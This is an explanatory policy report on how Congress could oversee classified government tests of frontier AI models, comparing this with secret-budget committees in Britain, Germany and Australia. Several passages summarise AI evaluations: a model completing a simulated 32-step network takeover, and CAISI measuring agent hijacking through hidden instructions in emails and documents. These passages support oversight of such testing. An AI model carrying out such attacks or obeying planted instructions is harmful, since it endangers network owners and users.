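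The senator can't simply share the NSA's results with the Commerce Committee, even though it oversees CAISI. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the Intelligence Committee in 1976, the Intelligence Committee can share its secrets with another committee or senator, but it has to keep a written record of who received them. That would be a sensible way to get the results to the senators who know most about civilian testing, but it requires the Intelligence Committee's cooperation.

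Section 8 of the resolution also gives the Senate a way to make classified information public:

1. The Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, and notifies the President after consulting the Senate's leaders.
2. The committee may publish after five days, unless the President personally objects in writing and certifies that the harm outweighs the public interest.
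3. If the President objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in a closed session.
4. The Senate then votes in public on whether to approve disclosure, refuse it or leave the decision to the committee.

The Senate has apparently never used this rule to publish a secret over a President's objection. The House has a similar rule, which its Intelligence Committee used in 2018 to release a Republican memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but Trump welcomed that release. A majority from the President's party is unlikely to publish a test result that the White House wants to hide, though Democrats would have the votes to try from January.

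As a last resort, a member of Congress acting alone can disclose secret material in a legislative proceeding. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned in any other place for what they say in either chamber. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, and put the rest in the subcommittee's record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that neither he nor his aide had to answer to a grand jury for what they did at the meeting, but that the clause did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

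A senator could therefore read out an AI test result on the Senate floor without risking prosecution for the speech, though giving the document to a journalist would be far riskier. The clause doesn't stop the Senate from punishing its own members. Resolution 400 requires the Ethics Committee to investigate an unauthorised disclosure and allows it to recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. The agency might also tell the committee less afterwards. And if the result described an unrepaired flaw, reading it out would help attackers as well as voters. The senator would do better to say publicly that the government had found a serious danger and was withholding the details, if the committee agreed that this much was unclassified.

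### The case for closed sessions

Speed is the strongest argument for closed sessions. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, an agency can brief Congress that week on whatever it knows. A written report may take months and would have to go through several offices, each with a reason to soften it. If a model can already attack hospitals, a committee needs a rough answer quickly more than a polished one months later.

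Officials can also speak more frankly in closed hearings. An NSA official might admit that the agency doesn't understand why a model behaved as it did, or that CISA lacks the staff to warn every company at risk. Few officials would say that in front of cameras or put it in a report that might leak. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain decisions about model safety in public because the consequences are so large. He is right that the decisions and the reasons for them should be public, but a committee that insisted on hearing everything in public would learn much less about unfixed flaws and failed tests.

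Finally, members can ask about things that nobody thought to put in a report. At the Mythos demonstration in May, they asked whether the government was using the model, and they asked about CISA in particular. CISA reportedly didn't have it, although the NSA did. A technical report on Mythos would probably not have mentioned that the agency responsible for defending civilian networks didn't have the model. Members could ask about CISA because they already knew its job. To ask equally good questions about a classified test, they would need to read the test record before the officials arrived.

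## Access to restricted reports

A legislator who has read the record of a test can check what officials say about the test, if the record is detailed enough. Nobody can learn much from "the model failed the cyberattack test" without knowing how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

### What makes a test checkable

A reader first needs to know which version of the model the testers had, because companies often change a model without changing its name. The reader also needs to know whether the safeguards were on, since a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported in May 2026 that developers therefore give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and that the centre had run more than 40 evaluations. It is just as important to know which tasks the testers set, because an official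 could use "advanced cyber capability" to describe breaking into one badly maintained web server or taking over a bank's network, which is far harder.

The result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, including which tools they gave it and how much computing they paid for. A reader can use the number of attempts to estimate how much of a score might be luck. The reader also needs to know the threshold score at which officials treat a model as dangerous, and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

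### A worked example

In spring 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

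An official's one-page summary of this result for Congress might say that Mythos Preview can take over a simulated company network and that no earlier model could. That would be accurate, but it would leave out that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

Whether an attack has a 7% or a 30% chance of success makes a large difference if the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 30% at the lower rate and about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) at the higher one. A legislator with the full results could do this calculation and ask whether a real company would notice the first failed attack and block the rest.

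The summary also leaves out the computing budget. The Decoder reported that the institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and that the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore do better. The institute's graph marks 10 million tokens as the point where its samples start to get smaller, so results beyond it deserve less weight.

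The model's name isn't enough either. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month after the launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That is twice the earlier rate, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this makes a real improvement more likely. A legislator who knew only the name might think the first test still described the model that companies were using in May.

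Much can also depend on the testers' choices, which a summary giving only a percentage would leave out. In a published 21-page assessment of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI measured how often hidden instructions in an email, calendar event or document could hijack an AI agent. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and reported the results for the best ones, since a real attacker would use whatever works. The testers chose those attacks on one set of examples and measured them on another, because using the same examples for both would have made lucky attacks look better than they were.

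CAISI committed in advance to its list of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, so it couldn't drop any whose results it disliked. One was a software test it had kept private. DeepSeek had rated the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's results put it closer to the older GPT-5, according to Digital Today. CAISI explained that it left two tests out of its cost comparison because its method didn't yet support one and the other had a technical problem.

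Such details matter most when the government would welcome a particular answer. In the key findings of an earlier report, CAISI stated that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, a figure an American official would be happy to repeat. To judge whether the comparison was fair, a reader would need to know how the testers chose the American model, and a one-page summary would probably leave that out.

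### Forms of access

Even a full report may not reveal that the testers gave the model a broken tool. To find that out, somebody has to read what the model wrote during the attempts. The main forms of access differ a good deal in what they let a reader check:

| Form | Who reads | What they can verify | What they may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in a secure reading room | Members and some cleared staff | Methods, scores and whether the conclusions follow from them | Usually nothing beyond others with the same access |
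| Raw records | A few cleared staff or advisers | Whether the scores match what the model did, and whether testers left out any attempts | Findings to the committee; the public gets only what officials declassify |
| Classified report with a public summary | Committees read both; the public reads the summary | Committees can compare the two; the public can't | Anyone can repeat the summary |
| Inspector general's review | The inspector general's staff read agency records; committees usually get the report | Whether officials followed the rules, hid tests or misspent money | A full version to cleared committees, sometimes a public one |
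| GAO audit | GAO's cleared auditors, then the committees that asked for it | Costs, methods and results at several agencies, where GAO can get the records | A restricted version to cleared readers, often with a public one |

A report can be provided quickly in a reading room, but a member with an hour to read it is unlikely to notice if the testers used the wrong version of a model. The member could bring a specialist with a security clearance, if the rules allow it and the committee has one.

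A public summary can reach experts who would never get a clearance. It is most useful if the committees can compare it with the full report and complain when officials have softened it. Officials also tend to underestimate how much they can safely publish. Congress required the government to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public learned a good deal from the redacted versions about surveillance programmes that officials had hidden for years, as Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center points out in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025).

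An inspector general works inside the agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The CIA's inspector general investigated the agency's secret interrogations long before most of Congress knew about them. His staff viewed the interrogation tapes, and he finished a critical report in May 2004. At first, only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read it, and the public waited years for a redacted version. An inspector general could check whether the NSA had left any tests off its list of AI evaluations, but would need to hire someone who knows how to run evaluations to judge their quality.

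The executive also has some control over these investigators. The Defense Secretary can, on national security grounds, stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an intelligence matter, though Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A successor who wants to keep the job may be reluctant to investigate a test that the White House wants to hide.

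### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO is more independent than an inspector general because it works for Congress, but it has trouble getting records from intelligence agencies. It can legally demand records from most agencies and sue for them, though it can't sue for records on activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 1988 the Justice Department argued that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities at all because Congress had given that job to the intelligence committees, but GAO disagreed.

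Congress tried to settle the matter in 2010 by ordering the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, tells agencies to cooperate with GAO but makes a large exception. Agencies should generally not give GAO information that falls within the intelligence committees' responsibilities for audits of "core" intelligence work, which covers collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding.

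Testing whether a company's model can attack a network doesn't clearly fall within the exception. GAO could argue that the tests are cybersecurity work and so fall outside it. The NSA could reply that the results reveal its collection methods, or that any question about cost concerns intelligence funding. Congress ordered the executive branch to issue the directive, so it could replace the directive with a law that names the AI tests and gives GAO access to them.

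Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the June order gives GAO no role, but GAO doesn't need the President to give it one. It could audit CAISI now and ask CISA and the Treasury about their parts in the classified tests. The committees also have to request this work. In 2008 the head of GAO told senators that his staff still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because Congress wasn't requesting any audits there.

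### The shortage of qualified readers

Access to the records would do little good if nobody working for the committee could understand them. Few people with security clearances have recently run AI evaluations, and AI companies pay those people much better than Congress does. A reviewer from one of those companies may own shares in it or hope to return.

Congress once employed technical experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff, but it closed the office in 1995. GAO has since built a science and technology team and could lend staff to a committee. In 2021 Senate leaders agreed to let each senator have one personal aide with access to the most restricted intelligence. This gives senators outside the intelligence committee someone to consult, though the aide is more likely to be a defence policy specialist than an engineer.

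The executive branch has trouble finding such people too. The June order told officials to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that began in December 2025 and had hired only ten people by the time Trump signed the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House also wants to cut CISA's budget by another $700 million. Some former CISA staff already know how to handle classified cyber work, so they would be obvious candidates for a committee to hire.

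A small team could improve oversight. Four reviewers would cost $1.4 million a year, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. They couldn't repeat many tests, but they could read a sample of the attempts and ask the NSA why it stopped a run early.

### The Senate study of CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's secret prisons is the best evidence for the value of reading the documents. In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed its interrogation tapes. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that written cables described the interrogations just as well, and let the committee's staff read them. The interrogations described in the cables were so much worse than what the CIA had told the committee that in March 2009 the members voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

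The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it had leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network it had set up for them. It hired contractors to read every document before handing it over. The committee received more than six million pages, and the arrangement cost the CIA about $40 million. Republicans later complained about the expense, while Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the committee, blamed the CIA's demands for most of it.

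Republicans withdrew from the study in 2009, after the Attorney General widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations. The investigation also made CIA employees hard to interview, so the staff relied on documents and earlier interviews by others. Critics called this the study's main flaw, because nobody could explain what an officer had meant in a cable. The complaint was fair, but a cable written in 2002 is often better evidence of what happened than an interview eight years later with someone who might face prosecution.

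The committee approved the study in December 2012 by nine votes to six. The final version has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes. The staff compared what the CIA had told Congress, the White House and the public with its internal records. The CIA had said that it held fewer than 100 detainees, but the records showed at least 119, of whom at least 26 didn't meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The staff also examined 20 cases that the CIA had often cited as successes for its harsh methods, and found that its claims were wrong in fundamental respects. Members could not have discovered all this in a briefing. The CIA admitted to some mistakes but maintained that interrogations of these detainees had produced valuable intelligence.

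Because the staff worked on the CIA's network, the agency could also interfere with the investigation. In 2010 CIA personnel twice removed documents that the staff had already received, about 920 in all. That year the staff also found drafts of an internal review, prepared for CIA director Leon Panetta, that agreed with some of the study's harshest findings. They later took part of it to the committee's own secure office, fearing that it might disappear too. The CIA suspected them of getting the review improperly, searched their side of the network in January 2014, and asked the Justice Department to investigate them.

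In a Senate speech that March, Feinstein said the CIA might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the committee. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly accessed the committee's files or helped others do so. He also found that the allegation against the committee's staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, partly because it thought the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on rules for the network.

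On 9 December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published 525 pages, about 8% of the study's length. The rest is still secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the full study belonged to Congress, so the public couldn't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. After Republicans took control of the Senate, the committee's new chairman asked agencies to return their copies, and several did in 2017. One copy is among President Obama's records.

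Nearly six years passed between the vote and the publication, which would be far too slow for a test of an AI model that its maker may replace in three months. The amount of material could be just as large. If Mythos had used its full budget in all ten attempts, the record would be a billion tokens long, or about 1.5 million printed pages. Much of that might be the model rereading the same text, but reviewers would still have to take samples or search with software. They should work on a computer that the NSA doesn't control, from a complete copy with a list of every file, so they can tell if anything disappears.

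### The double black box

People wrote the CIA's records for other people to understand, but an investigator who reads an AI model's files can't work out from them what it will do next. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, argues that this makes the ordinary problem of secrecy worse. The two black boxes of the title are the secrecy of national security work and the opacity of AI. The book covers the government's own use of AI, for example in choosing military targets or writing intelligence reports.

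Secrecy and the difficulty of understanding AI compound each other because each weakens the usual way around the other. If a public AI system makes strange decisions, outside researchers can test it without understanding how it works. A cleared lawyer can follow the reasoning in a secret programme's file if the programme uses ordinary methods. When a secret programme uses AI, outsiders can't test the system and the lawyer can't follow its reasoning. Legislators may not even know that AI contributed to an error, so they wouldn't know to investigate it.

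Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and keep it out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Agencies would report on such systems much as they report on covert action. They would also notify Congress of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution requires when a President sends troops into hostilities. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI and a board of independent experts with clearances, and she wants agencies to be much more open about how they intend to use AI.

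Patel supports most of this but doubts that the reporting would work. A covert operation is a single event that officials can report, while an AI system on a battlefield may run day and night. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs to hear about, and might lack people who could understand them. Deeks also sees technology companies as a possible check. Patel thinks this is unlikely because they want to sell AI to the same agencies. Deeks became more pessimistic about the companies while writing the book, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. At the same event, Martin Lederman of Georgetown questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use.

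Lederman's doubt is reasonable for tasks like translation, where an analyst can check samples. It is weaker for a new model's ability to attack networks, because the developer may not know what the model can do until somebody tests it. Patel's objection about timing matters less for the June 2026 tests, because the NSA could report each evaluation when it ends. The expert board would be harder to get. It would probably be modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

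### Outside reviewers with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using outside reviewers who already have security clearances. It objects that under the June order the NSA Director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for a government agency but are run by universities, non-profits or companies, as independent assessors. Candidates include MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The NSA and other agencies would still make the final decision.

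The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and the limits on their outside work mean that they depend on the government for money, not on AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a centre must have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency, and this relationship is supposed to help it give objective advice. But the NSA itself sponsors one of the proposed assessors, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre might well find a technical mistake, but reporting it would mean criticising its main customer. It would be more useful to Congress if the law required it to send its findings to the committees and the NSA at the same time.

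Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would have private auditors examine the companies' models. According to Transformer, CAISI would license the auditors, and leading developers would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. A committee could compare the auditors' results with the NSA's, though the auditors wouldn't review the NSA's tests. If an auditor found a dangerous ability that the NSA had missed, the committee could ask the NSA about it.

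Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and generally follow its recommendations. Errors in the NSA's tests would then have more serious consequences, which is a good reason to have someone else check the tests.

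### The November 2026 order on contractors

A committee that can't get a test record from the NSA might ask a contractor that ran the test. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, makes this much harder. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency decides are protected by executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain government discussions confidential. If a contractor disobeys, agencies must consider ending its contracts or barring it from future ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide to the order, *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

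The order came less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that the White House presented it as protection against congressional leaders who harass private companies. Representative Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, called it an attack on Congress's right to conduct oversight, according to the same article. Four days before the order, the White House counsel had told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. CAISI's scientists would presumably need that approval too.

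The order doesn't define a congressional request. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* (2026), the order could therefore cover an informal question from a single member as well as a subpoena, and it has no procedure for resolving disputes over privilege. It also sets no time limit for the privilege review, so a company that ran tests for the NSA could tell the White House about a committee's letter in January and still be waiting for permission to answer in June.

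The order still lets a contractor hand over material that isn't privileged, after giving notice. Privilege traditionally protects advice and deliberation more than facts, and a record of what a model typed during a simulated attack is hard to describe as advice to the President. But a cautious company may withhold the record anyway, because it has much more to lose from offending its customer than from annoying a committee. If the record is classified, the contractor also needs to be sure that the committee may receive it.

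The order could also affect the AI developers that have been briefing Congress. Mayer Brown warns that it may cover any company with a federal contract, even if a request has nothing to do with that contract. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. If a committee asked the company what it had told the NSA about a new model, OpenAI would probably have to notify the White House before replying. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors also work under federal contracts, so the White House would learn of any question Congress asked them about a test.

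Two laws bar most contractors from punishing employees who report serious wrongdoing to members of Congress or committee staff, and the order doesn't change them. But those laws don't cover the intelligence agencies, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). Someone testing models for the NSA would have to rely on separate rules for intelligence whistleblowers, which protect disclosures through fewer channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees.

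The order may not survive in court. IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* (2026) reports doubts raised by Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts. She cites a 1957 Supreme Court ruling that recognised Congress's power to investigate waste and corruption in government departments, and a 1996 ruling that gave contractors some free-speech protection. Nobody had tested the order in court when she raised these doubts. The budget office has no deadline for telling agencies how to enforce the order, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), so contractors may spend months unsure of what they have to do.

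Without waiting for a court ruling, Congress could pass a law requiring every AI evaluation contract to make the contractor deliver the full test record to named committees on the same day the agency gets it. Because the order applies only as far as existing law allows, a contractor could then cite its legal duty to deliver the record. A committee could also have GAO hire its own reviewers, who would work for Congress but would still need the NSA to give them the files.

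## How Britain, Germany and Australia oversee secret budgets

In Britain, Germany and Australia, the government needs the support of the lower house of parliament to stay in office. The majority there almost never refuses money to a secret agency, because it would be voting against ministers it had put in power. Most of the scrutiny takes place in small committees, whose jobs differ between the three countries. Britain's committee examines both spending and operations but approves neither. In Germany, one panel approves the secret services' budgets and another oversees what they do. Australia's committee reviews spending after the event, and the law bars it from reviewing particular operations.

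### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading models before release and tells British and allied officials what it finds. In 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff.

Parliament approves this money in the same way as money for any other civilian work. Before the financial year starts on 1 April, the House of Commons votes an advance to keep departments running. The government then presents its estimates, which set out each department's proposed spending for the year, and the Commons usually approves them by the summer. MPs can reduce or reject an estimate, but only ministers can propose an increase. MPs also can't write conditions into an estimate, so they can't fence money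 as Congress does.

By convention, a government that can't get its spending through the Commons must resign or call an election. An MP from the governing party won't risk that just to read a test report. The Commons is usually said to have last refused a request for money in 1919, when MPs wouldn't pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

The institute is also easy to overlook. DSIT spends roughly £15 billion a year, mostly on research, and the institute accounts for less than 0.5% of that. In a memorandum explaining one of its estimates for 2025–26, DSIT listed £141 million of extra money for the satellite company Eutelsat, more than twice the institute's annual budget. An MP reviewing the memorandum would probably look at the larger item first.

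Some of the money for the institute's work doesn't come from Parliament. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. With contributions from Microsoft and others, the project had more than £27 million. The institute also tests OpenAI's models. The contributions pay for research and don't replace the testing budget, but MPs couldn't control them by cutting the estimate.

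The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee oversees DSIT. It can question ministers and officials, ask for documents and publish a critical report, but it can't refuse the department's budget. Its members don't hold security clearances and have no regular arrangement for reading secret material. The committee can still cause public embarrassment. In May 2024, worried by suggestions that some developers hadn't given the institute early access to their models, it urged the next government to name any that had refused.

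That question concerned access to models. Neither this committee nor the Intelligence and Security Committee, which covers the secret agencies, appears to have reported publicly on the institute's unpublished test results, though either may have had a private briefing.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) through the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* to examine the "expenditure, administration and policy" of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. The committee's remit did not include operations until Parliament added them in Part 1 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, which limits when the committee can examine a particular operation. Normally, the committee and the Prime Minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. The committee can also consider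 an operation if the Prime Minister asks it to or the agency volunteers the information.

The committee has nine members from the two chambers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each chamber votes on the nominees from its own ranks. Members can read highly classified documents, though a minister can withhold some material. Each year Parliament approves a single public total for the three agencies, and the committee sees how they divide and spend it. The committee can criticise how the money is divided but can't block it.

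The Prime Minister also has power over what the committee publishes. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023) explains that the agencies can ask, on the Prime Minister's behalf, for the removal of passages they think would damage their work. Reports can also be slow to appear. According to the committee's *Iran Press Notice* (2025), it finished taking evidence on Iran in August 2023 and published its report in July 2025, after a general election had changed its membership.

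The committee's work on the mistreatment of detainees is the best test of what the 2013 powers added. In 2007 the committee cleared British agencies of complicity in the secret American transfers of terrorism suspects between countries. Court proceedings later showed that MI5 hadn't given it all the relevant documents. With its stronger powers, the committee returned to the subject and read about 40,000 original documents. In 2018 it reported 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that detainees were being mistreated. It couldn't have found these in the agencies' accounts. But the committee ended the inquiry early because it couldn't do the job properly after Theresa May's government restricted which officers it could question.

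For years the committee has also complained that the government moves security work to departments it can't oversee. The committee automatically covers only the three agencies, and can examine security work elsewhere in government only if a memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister lists that work. In its *Annual Report 2022–2023 Press Release* (2023), the committee accused the government of breaking commitments to Parliament and failing to add to the memorandum the parts of policy departments that had taken on security responsibilities. When it studied China, the committee found no evidence that these departments had the resources, expertise or knowledge to counter the more overt Chinese activity, a finding it repeated in its *Press Notice* (2025) of May 2025.

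The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations that the committee oversees, and DSIT is not one of them. The department's security work is growing, however. According to DSIT's annual report, in June 2025 it took over the Government Cyber Directorate from the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for protecting public services against cyberattacks. The science committee has authority over DSIT, which includes the AI Security Institute, but it has no routine access to secrets. The ISC has that access but no authority over the department. The ISC could ask GCHQ about any tests that the agency helped with, but it would depend on GCHQ having kept the results. The Prime Minister could give the ISC authority over DSIT without a new law by agreeing to amend the memorandum.

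The ISC has also complained about who controls its own budget. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, controls the committee's staff and budget even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. Hansard's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025) records that when an MP raised the committee in the Commons in June 2025, Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, replied that the Cabinet Office engaged with it constructively. In a July *Press Notice* (2025), the committee repeated its view that an overseer should not be "beholden to" an organisation it oversees. That December, in its *Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), it welcomed the "first signs of action" on its governance, resources and remit.

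In Britain, the executive has some control over the budget of the legislature's oversight committee. A government could therefore limit scrutiny by leaving the committee with too few staff to read the documents it receives, without refusing to provide any.

### Germany's confidential budget panel

German legislators can refuse individual lines of a secret budget. Section 10a of the Federal Budget Code allows the Bundestag, the lower house, to approve secret spending on the condition that a small panel of budget committee members, the *Vertrauensgremium*, approves the detailed plans. The law describes this as an exception for compelling reasons of secrecy, but a panel has done this work since 1986, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025). It covers the foreign intelligence service (BND), the domestic service (BfV) and the military counter-intelligence service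 (MAD).

Germany's Vertrauensgremium, the Bundestag panel that reviews the intelligence services' secret budgets, described its procedure in the *Bericht über die Tätigkeit des Vertrauensgremiums* (2025). The finance ministry sends the panel a draft plan for each service. The panel meets in secret, questions the head of the service and a senior ministry official, and hears from the Federal Court of Audit, which audits government spending. It can then approve the plan or change it. It passes only the final total to the budget committee, which puts that figure into the budget that the whole Bundestag votes on. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2014), concluded that the other members of the budget committee are not allowed to deal with the plans.

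The public can therefore see whether the panel has changed a service's total, but not whether it has moved money around inside the plan. These are the totals, in millions of euros:

| Service | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (government draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence (BND) | 1,028 | 1,030 | 1,083 | 1,189 |
| Domestic intelligence (BfV) | 488.4 | 469.5 | 468.9 | 512.1 |
| Military counter-intelligence (MAD) | 20.0 | 181.0 | 205.3 | 288.4 |

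From 2022 to 2024, all nine totals in the final budgets matched the government's drafts. Outsiders can't tell whether the panel made large changes within the plans, ministries dropped requests they expected it to refuse, or the panel simply agreed with the government, whose parties held most of the filled seats. The panel's 13 meetings between September 2023 and February 2025 took place on just four days, which left little time to debate plans worth nearly €1.8 billion a year.

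The jump in the MAD's budget in 2023 is the panel's clearest documented success. The defence ministry had been paying for the service's staff, buildings and computers out of other parts of the defence budget, so the €20 million in the public budget covered only a fraction of its real cost. On the auditors' recommendation, the panel required the government to give the service its own chapter in the budget and put these costs there. The published figure therefore rose ninefold even though the service hadn't grown ninefold. The change gave legislators and the public a far more accurate figure without revealing any operation.

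The panel has also had some success with regular reports. In 2017 it asked the government for an update on a large satellite project by 30 September each year. The government delivered the written reports on time throughout the 2021–2025 parliament, and the panel discussed each one at its next meeting. The panel also gets an annual list of payments to outside consultants. The government has a good reason to meet these deadlines because it has to ask the same dozen people for next year's money.

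The panel had less influence over the 2025 budget. It started work on the plans in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed the next month and the panel never voted on them. The services stayed open because the German constitution lets the government maintain existing institutions when there is no budget. This had a similar effect to an American stopgap law, since the money continued and the panel lost its chance to refuse any of it.

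Electing members by majority vote also creates a problem, because it lets the majority in the Bundestag decide which of its opponents may check its spending. The candidate of the far-right AfD never got enough votes, so one of the 13 seats stayed empty. There may be good reasons to keep the domestic service's secret plans from a party that the service has investigated.

### Separating money from operations

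A different German panel, the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, watches what the services do. One advantage of this division is that members of the budget panel already have experience reading spending plans. They also have no record of overseeing operations to defend, whereas a committee that had heard about a failing programme for years might be reluctant to cut its funding, because that would mean admitting it should have questioned the programme earlier. And a service that wants to mislead parliament has to give both panels the same false story.

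The disadvantage is that one group learns that an operation failed while another decides whether to keep paying for it. The budget panel hears about threats, such as Russian sabotage, but only to judge whether the services have the staff and equipment they need. A budget panel can easily approve a reasonable amount for interception equipment without learning how the service uses it.

Something similar happened at the BND, which for years searched the communications it intercepted for terms the NSA had supplied. Some of those terms targeted European governments and companies. BND staff had found many improper terms by 2013, but the Chancellor's office said it didn't learn the full extent of the problem until 2015. Neither panel had stopped the practice. A temporary committee of inquiry, which could summon witnesses and demand files, uncovered much of it.

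German law now connects the budget panel and the oversight panel. The chair, deputy chair and one other member of each can attend the other's meetings, and all members of both can attend when the budget panel discusses the services' plans. An older Bundestag bill had proposed letting the chairs and deputy chairs attend each other's meetings because the panels needed to cooperate more closely. A permanent commissioner investigates for the oversight panel under a law on the Bundestag's control of the services, and the budget panel can also give the commissioner assignments. The Federal Court of Audit reports its findings to both panels. These links seem better than merging the panels, because members can follow a doubtful programme in both without having to do both jobs.

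### Australia's review of administration and expenditure

Australia was slower to trust legislators with secrets. In 1984 Justice Robert Hope, who had led a major inquiry into the intelligence agencies, advised against a parliamentary committee because he thought ministers and an independent inspector-general would provide enough oversight. Parliament created one anyway in 1986, according to the first chapter of the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's report on a 2025 reform bill. At first the new committee could examine only ASIO, the domestic security service, and only on matters referred by a minister or one of the chambers.

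The Intelligence Services Act 2001 is the current legal basis for Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. The original section 29, reprinted in the Australian Parliament's *Appendix A*, required the committee to review the "administration and expenditure" of three agencies, including their annual financial statements. Parliament later extended the review to six agencies. The committee says it receives classified submissions from the agencies, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security and the national audit office. It can recommend changes but cannot refuse an agency's budget.

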